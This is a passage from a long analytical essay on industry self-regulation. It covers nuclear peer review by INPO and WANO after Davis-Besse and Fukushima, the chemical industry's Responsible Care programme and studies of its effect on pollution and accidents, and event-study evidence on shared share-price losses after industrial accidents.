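On 5 March 2002 maintenance workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had the near miss before Three Mile Island, found a hole the size of a football in the head of the reactor vessel. Boric acid leaking from cracked tubes had eaten into the metal. The hole caused no accident or problems while the reactor was running, but it brought one of the three barriers between the fuel and the environment close to failure, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called it the most serious safety issue facing the country's commercial nuclear industry since 1979.

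INPO had given Davis-Besse a 1, its best grade. In notes written for his students in 2006 (*Davis Besse Assignment*, MIT OpenCourseWare), the MIT professor Andrew Kadak took this grade as proof that INPO's evaluation programme was ineffective. He accepted that nobody had realised this type of corrosion was possible. But the plant's managers had not acted on visible signs of a major leak, and Kadak thought INPO should have noticed that they did not put safety first.

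The government's inspectors did no better. In April 2002, the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was one of the country's top performers on the same day that it reported how far corrosion had reduced the plant's safety margins, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*. Before that, it had allowed the owner, FirstEnergy, to delay the shutdown in which workers would look for cracked tubes. The NRC had earlier compared its own evaluations with INPO's, after the campaign group Public Citizen published a report that referred to INPO's. In a letter written after January 1994, it concluded that the two assessments of Davis-Besse were in substantial agreement. That agreement is reassuring only if the NRC and INPO were unlikely to miss the same problems.

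The failure also involved INPO's main job, which is to make sure that plants learn from each other. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an account of the NRC task force's findings, reports that the incident was preventable and that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up relevant operating experience. Two similar cases had occurred in 1987. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer 2002), a report for an Ohio radio station, says that a dozen European and Canadian plants had used a system for detecting such leaks for a decade, but no American plant had one. Before Three Mile Island, information about eleven valve failures had not been shared, and 23 years later the industry had made much the same mistake even though it now had INPO.

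Davis-Besse is only one case against INPO, which had graded more than sixty sites and whose low grades at Peach Bottom proved right. Peach Bottom's problems were easier for an inspector to see because its operators were careless in front of visitors. Davis-Besse had a good reputation and a defect that did not interfere with its output. A plant like that can look excellent by the usual measures because it postpones the inspections that would interrupt production. The hole was found in 2002, one of the years in which the typical American reactor had no scrams.

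INPO's confidential report to the utilities, leaked to the *New York Times* in November 2002, blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned that the problem might be wider than one plant. The report is evidence of the candour that INPO's defenders attribute to secrecy, though it came after the damage. The financial loss also supports Kadak's criticism. He estimated that the damage cost the utility between $600 million and more than $1 billion, and added that dealing with the leak at the plant early would have been far cheaper. FirstEnergy did not do so, although it had a strong financial reason to and belonged to an organisation whose purpose was to make it.

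### Fukushima and the limits of peer review

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, belonged to WANO, as did every other commercial nuclear operator in the world. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and then a tsunami struck the plant. The water flooded its emergency generators, the cooling failed and three reactors melted down.

In 2008, TEPCO's preliminary simulations suggested that it had seriously underestimated the tsunami risk. The company did not follow them up, and told Japan's nuclear regulator about them only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). Japanese operators also knew that European countries had greatly strengthened their plants against extreme natural events after a flood at the Blayais plant in France in 1999. Blandford and May write that the possibility of the tsunami "had been anticipated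 and disregarded".

Five months after the accident, Felgate asked an audience in Oxford whether WANO had failed. His figures suggest that peer review was patchy. WANO had reviewed every nuclear station in the world at least once and aimed to return every six years, but 21 stations had gone longer than that, some for 10 to 13 years. Each reactor was supposed to report at least one event a year so that others could learn from it, but about thirty reported nothing. Of the most important events of 2010, 62% were directly related to problems the industry already knew about.

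More frequent visits might not have prevented the Fukushima accident, however, because the reviews concentrated on other dangers. Felgate said that WANO had focused on preventing accidents and paid less attention to limiting the damage once one had begun. He expected that, among other changes, emergency preparedness would become a core subject of reviews and WANO would get some part in examining design. A team that watches operators at work is much more likely to notice that they are careless than that the sea wall is too low. Even if it did notice the wall, the remedy would be expensive and the benefit uncertain, and Blandford and May found that the industry was slowest to adopt lessons of that kind.

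The accident did get operators to look for weaknesses within two months. On 17 March WANO asked its members to check whether they could cope with floods, fires, earthquakes and a total loss of power. Operators replied for every commercial reactor except those at Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant Daini, and they identified many weaknesses. The most common, with 218 instances, was equipment needed in an earthquake but not built to withstand one. In 203 instances, emergency procedures were missing or needed revision. These gaps had remained through two decades of WANO membership.

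Fukushima is better evidence against WANO than against INPO, whose sanctions are stronger. But Davis-Besse was subject to those sanctions, and both INPO and the NRC had approved of the plant. In both cases, the peers failed to deal with a physical weakness that could be ignored for years with little consequence, even though an accident would have hurt others besides the plant's owner.

### The newcomers of 2026

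The companies that founded INPO did so just after an accident had threatened all their investments. A new group of reactor companies has not had that experience, and many have never built a reactor. In 2025 the US Department of Energy created a pilot programme that lets developers build and test reactors with its authorisation instead of an NRC licence. They must use their own money and sites, according to Nuclear News' *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025). A presidential order set a deadline of 4 July 2026 for at least three reactors to reach criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction. In *Launching into tomorrow*, Geiger (2026) described the result as an unprecedented race.

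In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in the reactor pilot, Natura Resources, was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo said it hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said membership was possible but made no commitment. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

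Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo, gave the fullest explanation. He said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because Aalo did not yet know how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors, and that adapting a model made for large plants also raised questions. Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said these companies want to make money, have not yet seen INPO save anyone money, and so are inclined to see it as more red tape.

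Place conceded that INPO had developed around large conventional reactors. He said it was inviting newcomers onto an advisory committee so that they could influence how it works, and he disputed that they were staying away. Eleven suppliers were in the programme, including younger firms such as TerraPower and X-energy. Another seven had signed confidentiality agreements, and INPO was in early talks with five more. Together these companies made up most of the leading firms in the new market. The few INPO had not spoken to included some in the pilot. Like INPO's founders, he mainly argued that the whole industry is at risk if part of it stays outside.

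That argument is stronger for the incumbents than for the start-ups they are trying to persuade. A utility with ten reactors could lose a great deal if a start-up's prototype failed, while a start-up can't lose more than its investors have put in. A start-up may also expect to escape blame for an accident elsewhere. Western companies could dismiss Chernobyl as someone else's technology, and a company with a small reactor of a new design could likewise dismiss an accident at a large old one. The public might not accept the distinction, but a company that believes in it could still put off joining.

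The newcomers also face few of the sanctions that keep utilities in INPO. Utilities need membership to get the property insurance that the NRC requires, but the pilot reactors have no NRC licence, so this pressure may not reach them. It may come later. Many of the developers are years from selling electricity, and Camacho notes that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The low number in April therefore shows that shared fate alone does not bring newcomers in early, but they may still join once they need insurance, trained operators and customers.

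The NRC has begun to rely more heavily on the industry's own efforts. It is cutting back oversight and shifting effort to licensing at the direction of the White House. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended a plan for fewer plant inspections by saying that the industry's safety culture is extremely robust, and he described INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He may well be right that INPO is more intrusive, but at Peach Bottom its warnings achieved little until the NRC closed the plant, so a weaker NRC could also mean a weaker INPO. After Davis-Besse, the NRC conceded that it had given the plant little attention for several years because others seemed to need it more. If it applied the same reasoning to all existing plants, INPO would have to find problems like the one at Davis-Besse by itself.

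## Chemicals after Bhopal: Responsible Care and its effect on pollution

Unlike Three Mile Island, which injured nobody, the accident that led American chemical makers to regulate themselves killed thousands of people. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, central India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The tank held about forty tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid used to make pesticides. The liquid reacted with the water and heated up, and a cloud of gas escaped over the crowded neighbourhoods around the plant while people slept. Estimates of the deaths vary widely, partly because many victims died long afterwards. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* puts the toll at 20,000. In August 1985, toxic gas also leaked from a Union Carbide plant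 at Institute, West Virginia, so Americans could not treat the danger as a foreign one.

Public opinion of the whole industry got much worse during the 1980s. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's 2000 study of the industry's response, reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. These figures cover the whole decade, so they do not show how much of the fall was due to Bhopal. The industry's own polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Outside those areas, the industry therefore had a reputation commons.

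Canada's chemical trade association launched Responsible Care in 1985, and its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), later adopted it. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, date the American programme to 1988, while King and Lenox date it to October 1989, when the CMA's members ratified it. Vidovic and her colleagues write that the CMA wanted to improve the industry's image and expected stricter regulation after the two Union Carbide accidents.

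A handful of sulphuric acid producers founded the CMA in 1872, originally to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it was still strongly committed to that purpose when it adopted Responsible Care. Unlike INPO, which does not lobby, the CMA was now supposed to make chemical companies behave better while also lobbying for them in Washington.

### What the members promised

Every CMA member had to adopt Responsible Care or leave the association. At the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output. Members accepted ten guiding principles, such as responding to the public's concerns about chemicals and promptly reporting hazards to officials, employees and customers. They also accepted six codes of management practice, which together contained more than a hundred practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety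 (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), employees' health, distribution, customers' handling of products, and relations with neighbours.

Through its code on neighbours, the association asked companies to prepare for emergencies with the surrounding community and listen to its views. Many plants set up community advisory panels, where residents meet managers regularly. The panels have lasted, and the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that its members took part in more than 230 of them in 2025 (*Responsible Care® Safety By The Numbers*, 2026).

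The codes listed practices for companies to follow but did not specify the results they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how large the reduction should be. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy this by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year. Its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. No outsider had to check it, and the public did not see it.

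The association had little power over a company that did nothing. Its policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason. Expulsion was also a weak threat because a company could do without a trade association much more easily than a nuclear utility could do without property insurance. From 1996 members could volunteer for a peer review of their management systems, but the reviewers did not check emissions or look for breaches of the law.

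Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, already saw this as a collective-action problem. Other scholars were more hopeful, including Joseph Rees, the historian of INPO, who published a study of the chemical industry in 1997. They thought companies might improve without formal penalties because their peers would embarrass them, managers would come to accept new standards as normal, or the programme would teach them cheaper and cleaner methods. The CMA held thousands of meetings a year at which leading companies could identify laggards and press them to improve. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran describe chief executives doing this at quarterly regional meetings.

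INPO's annual meeting of chief executives works similarly, but INPO's president arrives with grades from inspectors who have spent two weeks at each plant. Chemical executives mostly had to rely on what other companies said about themselves. Rees recognised that the nuclear industry had other advantages. It had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was what he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

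### The law that made plants publish their emissions

Congress responded to the same accidents with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. The law made factories report every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the reports in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory, whose records begin in 1987. The law applied to factories with at least ten full-time employees that made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way.

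Between 1987 and 1996 the chemical industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly 50%. Responsible Care began during those years, but it may not explain the fall, because a law also required companies to publish their emissions for the first time. An executive who saw a plant near the top of a local newspaper's list of polluters had a reason to cut its emissions whether or not the company belonged to the CMA. Nobody can measure the law's effect by comparing emissions before and after it, because there is no earlier inventory.

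Researchers can still separate the programme's effect from the law's, because the law applied to all chemical companies above its thresholds, while Responsible Care applied only to CMA members. If members and non-members cut their emissions equally, the law or another common influence could explain the fall, but the programme could not unless it also changed non-members' behaviour. However, publicity probably put more pressure on large, well-known companies, which were also more likely to be members, and this would make the programme look more effective than it was.

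### Members improved more slowly

King and Lenox made this comparison with data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They counted 130 participating firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, which together owned about a third of the plants.

To make a fair comparison, King and Lenox adjusted for differences in chemical toxicity and plant size. They weighted each chemical by the size of spill that the government treats as an emergency. This is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry that year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate, and a firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

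The firms that joined were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals, as one would expect, since such firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. They also worked in more polluting branches of the industry and polluted more than other firms in the same branch. This makes the programme's effect hard to judge. A heavy polluter may find it easy to improve because it has not yet taken the cheapest steps, or it may have joined because improving would be difficult and it wanted the protection of a good programme.

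King and Lenox first compared Responsible Care members with non-members that had similar emissions, size, visibility and line of business. Members improved more slowly from 1990 to 1996. They fell behind by about 6% of the typical spread between firms' scores each year, which is small for one year but adds up. King and Lenox then compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between firms, including unmeasured ones. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Very few firms joined or left during those years, so there was little data for this second comparison.

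King and Lenox also looked at whether the pace of improvement changed after the programme began. Among non-members, the average yearly reduction in emissions was about 11 percentage points greater in 1990–96 than in 1987–89. Among members, it was only about 2 points greater. They suggested that Responsible Care may have helped to reduce emissions at firms outside it, perhaps because critics turned their attention to companies it did not protect. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's benefit to the public. But the result would fit poorly with the theory that firms join such programmes in order to improve.

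Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox's models explained only a small part of the variation in how fast firms improved, since emissions often stay flat for years and then drop when a plant installs new equipment. They were therefore more confident that membership had not sped up improvement than that it had slowed it down.

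### A better comparison and a larger estimate

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the working paper for their 2013 study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for the fact that dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care. They also doubted some of the data behind the earlier study, which had estimated plants' size from their reports of changes in output. Plants might report a 20% fall in output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

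Their correction relies on companies joining Responsible Care as a whole, while pollution varies from plant to plant. Suppose local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Dow is therefore more likely to join, which would bring in all its plants, including one in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. If the Louisiana plant then becomes cleaner or dirtier than similar plants outside the programme, membership is a more plausible cause than anything that was already different about that plant.

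Economists call such an influence an instrumental variable. It must affect whether the firm joins but not affect the plant's pollution in any other way. The method would fail here if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to reduce its pollution in Louisiana. For firms with only one plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to use other instruments, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

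Without the correction, membership was associated with roughly a quarter more air pollution per employee, after allowing for the other characteristics measured. With it, the figure fell to about 5%, and the researchers could not rule out an effect of zero. Most of the apparent harm therefore reflected the kind of firm that joined. Even so, the researchers' range ran from a reduction of only 2% to an increase of 12%.

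People who cite this research give two different figures for the increase in pollution, 7 to 9% and 15.9%. They come from different versions of the study, both of which cover 1988 to 2001.

| | Working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 2,735 | 3,278 |
| Firms | 1,523 | 1,759 |
| Main measure | Toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee | Toxicity-weighted pollution |
| Average effect of membership | About 5% higher, not statistically significant | 15.9% higher |
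| Effect on pollution per employee | As above | 15.1% higher |
| Higher estimates for particular years | 7 to 9% | – |
| Average yearly fall at all plants | 6% | 4% |

The 7 to 9% was a secondary result in the working paper. It appeared only when the researchers estimated the effect separately for different groups of years, and it was significant only by a lenient standard. The published 15.9% is an average for the whole period. The change from pollution per employee to total pollution explains little of the gap, because the published figure per employee is almost as high. The published version has a fifth more plants and corrects slightly differently for firms' choice to join. Unlike the working paper, it does not list a firm's membership in the previous year among its instruments.

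The estimate also depends on the method. The working paper's main model controls for each plant's pollution in the previous year. When the researchers dropped this control and compared each plant with itself over time, their estimate rose from about 5% to 11%, but was still not significant. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than a figure like 15.9% suggests. With either method, the researchers did not find that membership reduced pollution on average.

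### How membership could make pollution worse

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that some firms used membership as a substitute for cleaning up, which would explain why they polluted more after promising to pollute less. The differences between plants fit this explanation. The dirtiest plants in the programme made some progress, perhaps because they learned from others or came under pressure, while plants that were already fairly clean tended to get worse. About a third of the observations of members' plants showed a statistically significant deterioration due to the programme, and only about 1% showed a significant improvement.

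Members of Responsible Care may also have faced less pressure from regulators. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, studied inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency. The agency carries out some inspections in response to accidents or complaints and plans others in advance. Members had fewer planned inspections than other firms, and possibly more lenient ones. These inspections covered safety, not emissions, so the finding does not directly explain the pollution results, but it does show that a firm could benefit from membership without proving that it had improved.

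Barnett and King found that one firm's accident did less damage to other chemical companies after the programme began, and this protection may also have created moral hazard. King and Lenox pointed out that the programme differs from Ostrom's fisheries because a fisherman suffers directly if his neighbours take too many fish, whereas a chemical company suffers from a competitor's pollution only if the public finds out and blames the industry.

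### Did the programme prevent accidents?

Pollution may be the wrong test for a programme that began in response to public fear of accidents. Only one of the six codes was mainly about pollution, and managers who remembered Bhopal may have focused more on process safety. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledged this and then studied accidents, using data on 2,963 plants for the same years.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership in Responsible Care reduced accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital by 69.3%, or 2.99 a year for every 100 plants. This is the best evidence in the programme's favour. The reduction would have saved members about $800 million a year, given typical property damage of $26 million per accident.

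In the raw figures, however, members' plants had more accidents, with 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12 at other plants. The researchers argue that members ran more dangerous plants and would have had many more accidents outside the programme. To correct for this, they again looked for something that made firms more likely to join without directly affecting accidents. They used the share of a firm's emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. The law already forced firms to cut these pollutants, which made it cheaper to join, and the equipment for capturing them has little to do with preventing falls or explosions.

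There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The model implies that, without Responsible Care, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at other plants. It also implies that, without the programme, members would have had 6.70 accidents per 100 plants that involved process safety or breaches of rules related to the programme's codes, which is impossible because these accidents are a subset of the total. The estimates are imprecise because serious accidents are rare. The data contained only 304, and the main results passed only the same lenient test as the working paper's figure of 7 to 9%.

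The researchers also matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, and estimated that the programme reduced accidents by 0.66 per 100 plants, or about 30% of the rate members would otherwise have had. This estimate is more believable, although matching cannot account for differences the researchers did not observe. Neither method showed how the programme worked. In the main model, the reduction in fatal accidents was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

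If the programme did prevent accidents but not pollution, the difference in cost is a likely reason. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that managers can prevent many accidents by focusing more on safety, that workers have an obvious interest in helping, and that the firm saves on insurance and legal claims. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment and may bring no profit, especially when the chemical is legal to release. The nuclear industry had also been quicker to adopt safety measures that paid for themselves.

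### Outside auditors

By 2002 the association had become the American Chemistry Council (ACC), and the programme was losing support. Vidovic and her colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original codes by then, up from 13% in 1988. A company that followed the codes was doing little more than the law required, and some members had begun to distinguish themselves from the programme. The growth in regulation also makes the research on the 1990s harder to interpret, because non-members increasingly had to do what members had promised.

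The ACC replaced the codes with a management system and announced that independent auditors would check it. Terry Yosie, the vice president in charge of Responsible Care, said the association was taking research by Lenox and other critics seriously, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The new requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. Accredited auditing firms visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants, and the member has to renew its certificate every three years. Members can choose a combined certificate that also satisfies ISO 14001. The association also began to publish environmental information about its members.

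Third-party certification answered the most common criticism of the programme, but it does not seem to have reduced emissions. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), the published version of the earlier draft, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants, so that anything affecting the whole industry would cancel out, and it allowed for firms' choice to join. Certification had no detectable effect on emissions. The earlier draft had found that emissions were falling in both groups and that certification did not make members' emissions fall faster.

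Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied the same approach to 1,136 plants over the same years. They found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Accidents are so rare that the study could have missed a modest improvement.

The timing may have hidden some of the benefit. Members knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, so some may have improved before the researchers' starting date. Others finished their first audits only in 2007, which left three years for any investment in cleaner equipment to show up. But the more important explanation is probably that auditors certify only that a company has a system for setting goals and checking its progress, and an excellent system can have modest goals. ISO 14001 works in the same way, yet Prakash and Potoski found less pollution at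 certified firms. Those firms had chosen certification, however, while the ACC required it of every member. Auditors may be able to identify companies that are willing to improve but not to make the others do so.

Certification provided outside checks but not necessarily sanctions. In 2013, Vidovic and her colleagues noted that critics doubted the ACC would ever expel a member, since it had expelled none for breaking the programme's rules in the years the critics had studied.

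### The industry's latest figures

The ACC still describes its problem much as it did after Bhopal. Its chief executive, Chris Jahn, said in an interview reported by Chemycal that any incident in the industry "gives us a black eye", whether or not the company involved is a member. He offered this as a reason for members to keep improving.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that the rate of injuries and illnesses among members' employees has fallen by more than 26% since 2017. The ACC says its members are five times safer than American manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the overall chemical industry. The rate for contractors, who often do maintenance at chemical plants, has fallen by only 11%. The most serious class of process safety events, which resemble Bhopal more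 closely than most injuries do, is down 24%.

These comparisons do not show that Responsible Care made members safer. The ACC does not adjust them for company size or type of work, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking. In the accident data for 1988 to 2001, members had a higher rate of serious accidents per plant than other firms. But their plants were much larger, with an average of 264 employees against 102 in the researchers' pollution data, so members had roughly half as many of these accidents per worker.

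The pollution figures have changed with the set of plants that report them. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) showed members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants up 2% since 2017, but it also showed a 14% increase in the number of plants reporting them. The 2025 edition showed these emissions down 6% since 2017, a slow decline of less than 1% a year. Both figures cover only members, so they don't show whether companies outside the programme did better or worse.

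## What share prices show about shared losses

Responsible Care did little or nothing to reduce pollution, but its members also hoped it would protect them from each other's accidents. Share prices are one way to check whether it did. If investors expect one company's accident to cost its competitors money, the competitors' shares should fall when the news breaks. An event study estimates how much of a change in share prices is due to a particular piece of news.

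### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with an accident. The most important is the movement of the stock market as a whole, so researchers first work out how each share normally responds to it. Barnett and King did this for chemical companies by using about a year of daily prices before each accident to fit a simple equation:

expected return = a + b × market return

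Here *a* is the share's usual return when the market does not move, and *b*, called beta, is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. If a share has an *a* of zero and a beta of 0.8, and the market falls by 1%, the share is expected to fall by 0.8%. If the share actually falls by 3%, its abnormal return is −2.2%. Researchers add up the daily abnormal returns for a few days after the event and average them over many companies, so that unrelated news about each company mostly cancels out.

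Abnormal returns measure investors' expectations because a share's price reflects the present value of the cash they expect from the company, as *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility* (2020) explains. After a competitor's accident, investors may expect stricter regulation, lost sales or difficulty getting insurance. A broker said after Bhopal that the disaster had given insurers an excuse to refuse cover, even for chemical operations that posed no danger to the public. Investors may also expect a company to win customers from the firm that had the accident, so the abnormal return reflects the net effect of these expectations.

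Share price reactions leave out harm that costs companies nothing, and they reflect only what investors did not already expect. If investors already think an industry is dangerous, they have already marked down its shares and learn little from another accident. A small fall may therefore mean either that investors trust the industry or that they already expected accidents.

### Utilities after three nuclear accidents

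The accident at Three Mile Island gave researchers an early chance to measure spillovers. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) examines the shares of other utilities, whose investors had good reason to sell as regulation tightened. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) summarises those results and reports a similar study of American utilities after Chernobyl.

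| Accident | US utilities | Average loss relative to expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, after five weeks | All 83 in the sample | 4% |
| | At least 20% nuclear | 6.6% |
| | Reactors from the same manufacturer | 6.9% |
| Chernobyl, over three days | All 99 in the sample | 2.1% |
| | No nuclear capacity | 0.2% (not statistically significant) |
| | More than 40% nuclear | 2.6% |
| | Nuclear plants under construction | 4.5% |
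| | Already in difficulty with regulators | 5.6% |

After Chernobyl, investors sold shares in the utilities that stricter regulation would hurt most, such as those with unfinished plants or existing disputes with the NRC. The number of people living near a company's reactors made no significant difference. Aktar took this as a sign that investors did not expect new rules to fall hardest on plants near cities, or did not think a similar disaster was a serious threat in the United States. He put American utilities' total losses at more than $7 billion, although the accident happened in another country at a reactor of a different design.

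Hill and Schneeweis (1983) studied 64 utilities after Three Mile Island and also found that the nuclear ones lost value. The non-nuclear companies' losses were not statistically significant, according to Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012), although the study is sometimes cited as evidence that the whole electricity industry suffered. Davidson and Thornton (1985) found no significant loss among members of the group that insured nuclear plants.

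Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, disagreed that other utilities had lost value. They followed 17 nuclear and 28 non-nuclear utilities for sixty weeks before and after the accident and found no lasting abnormal losses in either group. They also objected that the usual method assumes a share's beta stays the same, when an accident may change how risky investors think the company is. After allowing for this and for the effect one week's return can have on the next, they found no significant abnormal return even at General Public Utilities, which owned the damaged reactor. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* later set out their case against Bowen and colleagues.

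That last result weakens their argument. General Public Utilities cut its dividend and warned of bankruptcy within six weeks of the accident, so a test that finds no significant loss there could easily miss a smaller one elsewhere. The test averages the effect over sixty weeks, so a 4% loss becomes less than 0.1% a week, while the nuclear group's average return typically varied by about 2% from week to week. Chen and colleagues give good reason to doubt that investors permanently turned against nuclear utilities, but no good reason to doubt that they sold the shares in the first few weeks.

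Losses also varied by country. In the week after the tsunami struck Fukushima, nuclear companies lost value in Japan, France and Germany, but Ferstl and colleagues could not confirm a loss in the United States. They suggest that investors expected policy to change in the countries where nuclear shares fell. Within three days of the tsunami, the German government had announced that it would reconsider nuclear power. Shares in alternative energy companies rose, which is consistent with investors expecting governments to favour substitutes for nuclear power.

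### Recalls and the reaction to Bhopal

Firms can also suffer from a competitor's faulty product. Barnett and King cite *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, in which Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) found that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of fifty competitors fell by an average of 1%. The effect was stronger among car makers. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that had made them. If buyers had simply switched to another brand, competitors' shares would have risen.

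The result for cars is less certain than the one for drugs. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the recall evidence, and other research found that share prices recovered most of their losses about a week after a car recall. If so, investors may have overreacted at first, and a study that covers only the first few days would make a temporary loss look lasting.

Blacconiere and Patten (1994) found that shares in chemical companies other than Union Carbide fell after the Bhopal disaster, but less for companies that had already disclosed more about their environmental affairs. This fits the idea that an accident does less damage to a company when outsiders already know something about it. The difference may also mean that companies with less to hide had disclosed more.

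### Chemical companies and 92 accidents

Barnett and King compared many smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000, because a single disaster cannot show whether an industry becomes more or less vulnerable to shared blame. They searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks at chemical plants and refineries, and found 359 possible cases, of which 123 had enough information to use. They dropped 15 in which nobody was hurt, because these had not affected even the responsible company's share price, and another 15 that coincided with other important company news. They also excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme, which left 92 accidents.

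The 735 companies in the sample all had some chemical operations. After each accident, Barnett and King measured the other companies' abnormal returns over five days. They separated companies with a plant in the same narrow line of business as the accident from those in other parts of the industry. They also allowed for the number of employees injured and whether any had died.

| Period | Loss to other companies in the same line after an average accident | Share of the data | Approximate number of accidents |
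|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal | 0.3% | 4% | 4 |
| 1985 to 1989 | 1.1% | 17% | 16 |
| 1990 to 2000, after Responsible Care began | Negligible | 79% | 72 |

The accident counts are estimates based on each period's share of the data, assuming the sample included a similar number of companies for each accident.

A loss of 1.1% is substantial for a company that had done nothing wrong. Over the whole period, the companies responsible for the accidents lost about 1% on average. They were often large and diversified, which limited their percentage losses, but the comparison shows how much shared blame could matter in the years after Bhopal.

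Barnett and King also found that, before Responsible Care, an accident at a member of the trade association did about 0.8 percentage points more damage to other companies than one at a non-member. Once the programme existed, such an accident did about 0.3 points less. But members were no better protected than non-members from accidents at other companies. The programme seems to have reduced the damage that members did to others, with the benefit shared across the industry.

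This is an odd result for a programme meant to reassure people about its members. Investors apparently did not see membership as proof that a company was safe, or they would have worried less about members after an accident at someone else's plant. The result also means that non-members got the same protection without paying for it. Barnett and King could not explain why members kept paying, though they mention a suggestion that large chemical companies put pressure on their suppliers, many of which are in the same industry. They also found signs that the companies most inclined to join tended to lose more from other companies' accidents.

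### Was Responsible Care the cause?

The evidence for shared losses is stronger than the evidence that Responsible Care ended them. Researchers using different methods found losses at competitors in several industries. The claim that Bhopal made chemical companies more vulnerable depends on a baseline of about four accidents. Barnett and King estimate that spillovers were 0.75 percentage points smaller before Bhopal than in the five years after it, but the error range is about 0.1 to 1.4 points. They identified accidents from newspaper reports, so their data may omit some from the early 1980s, when few people took an interest in chemical accidents. If the missing accidents had little effect on other companies, the true increase after Bhopal was larger than the estimate.

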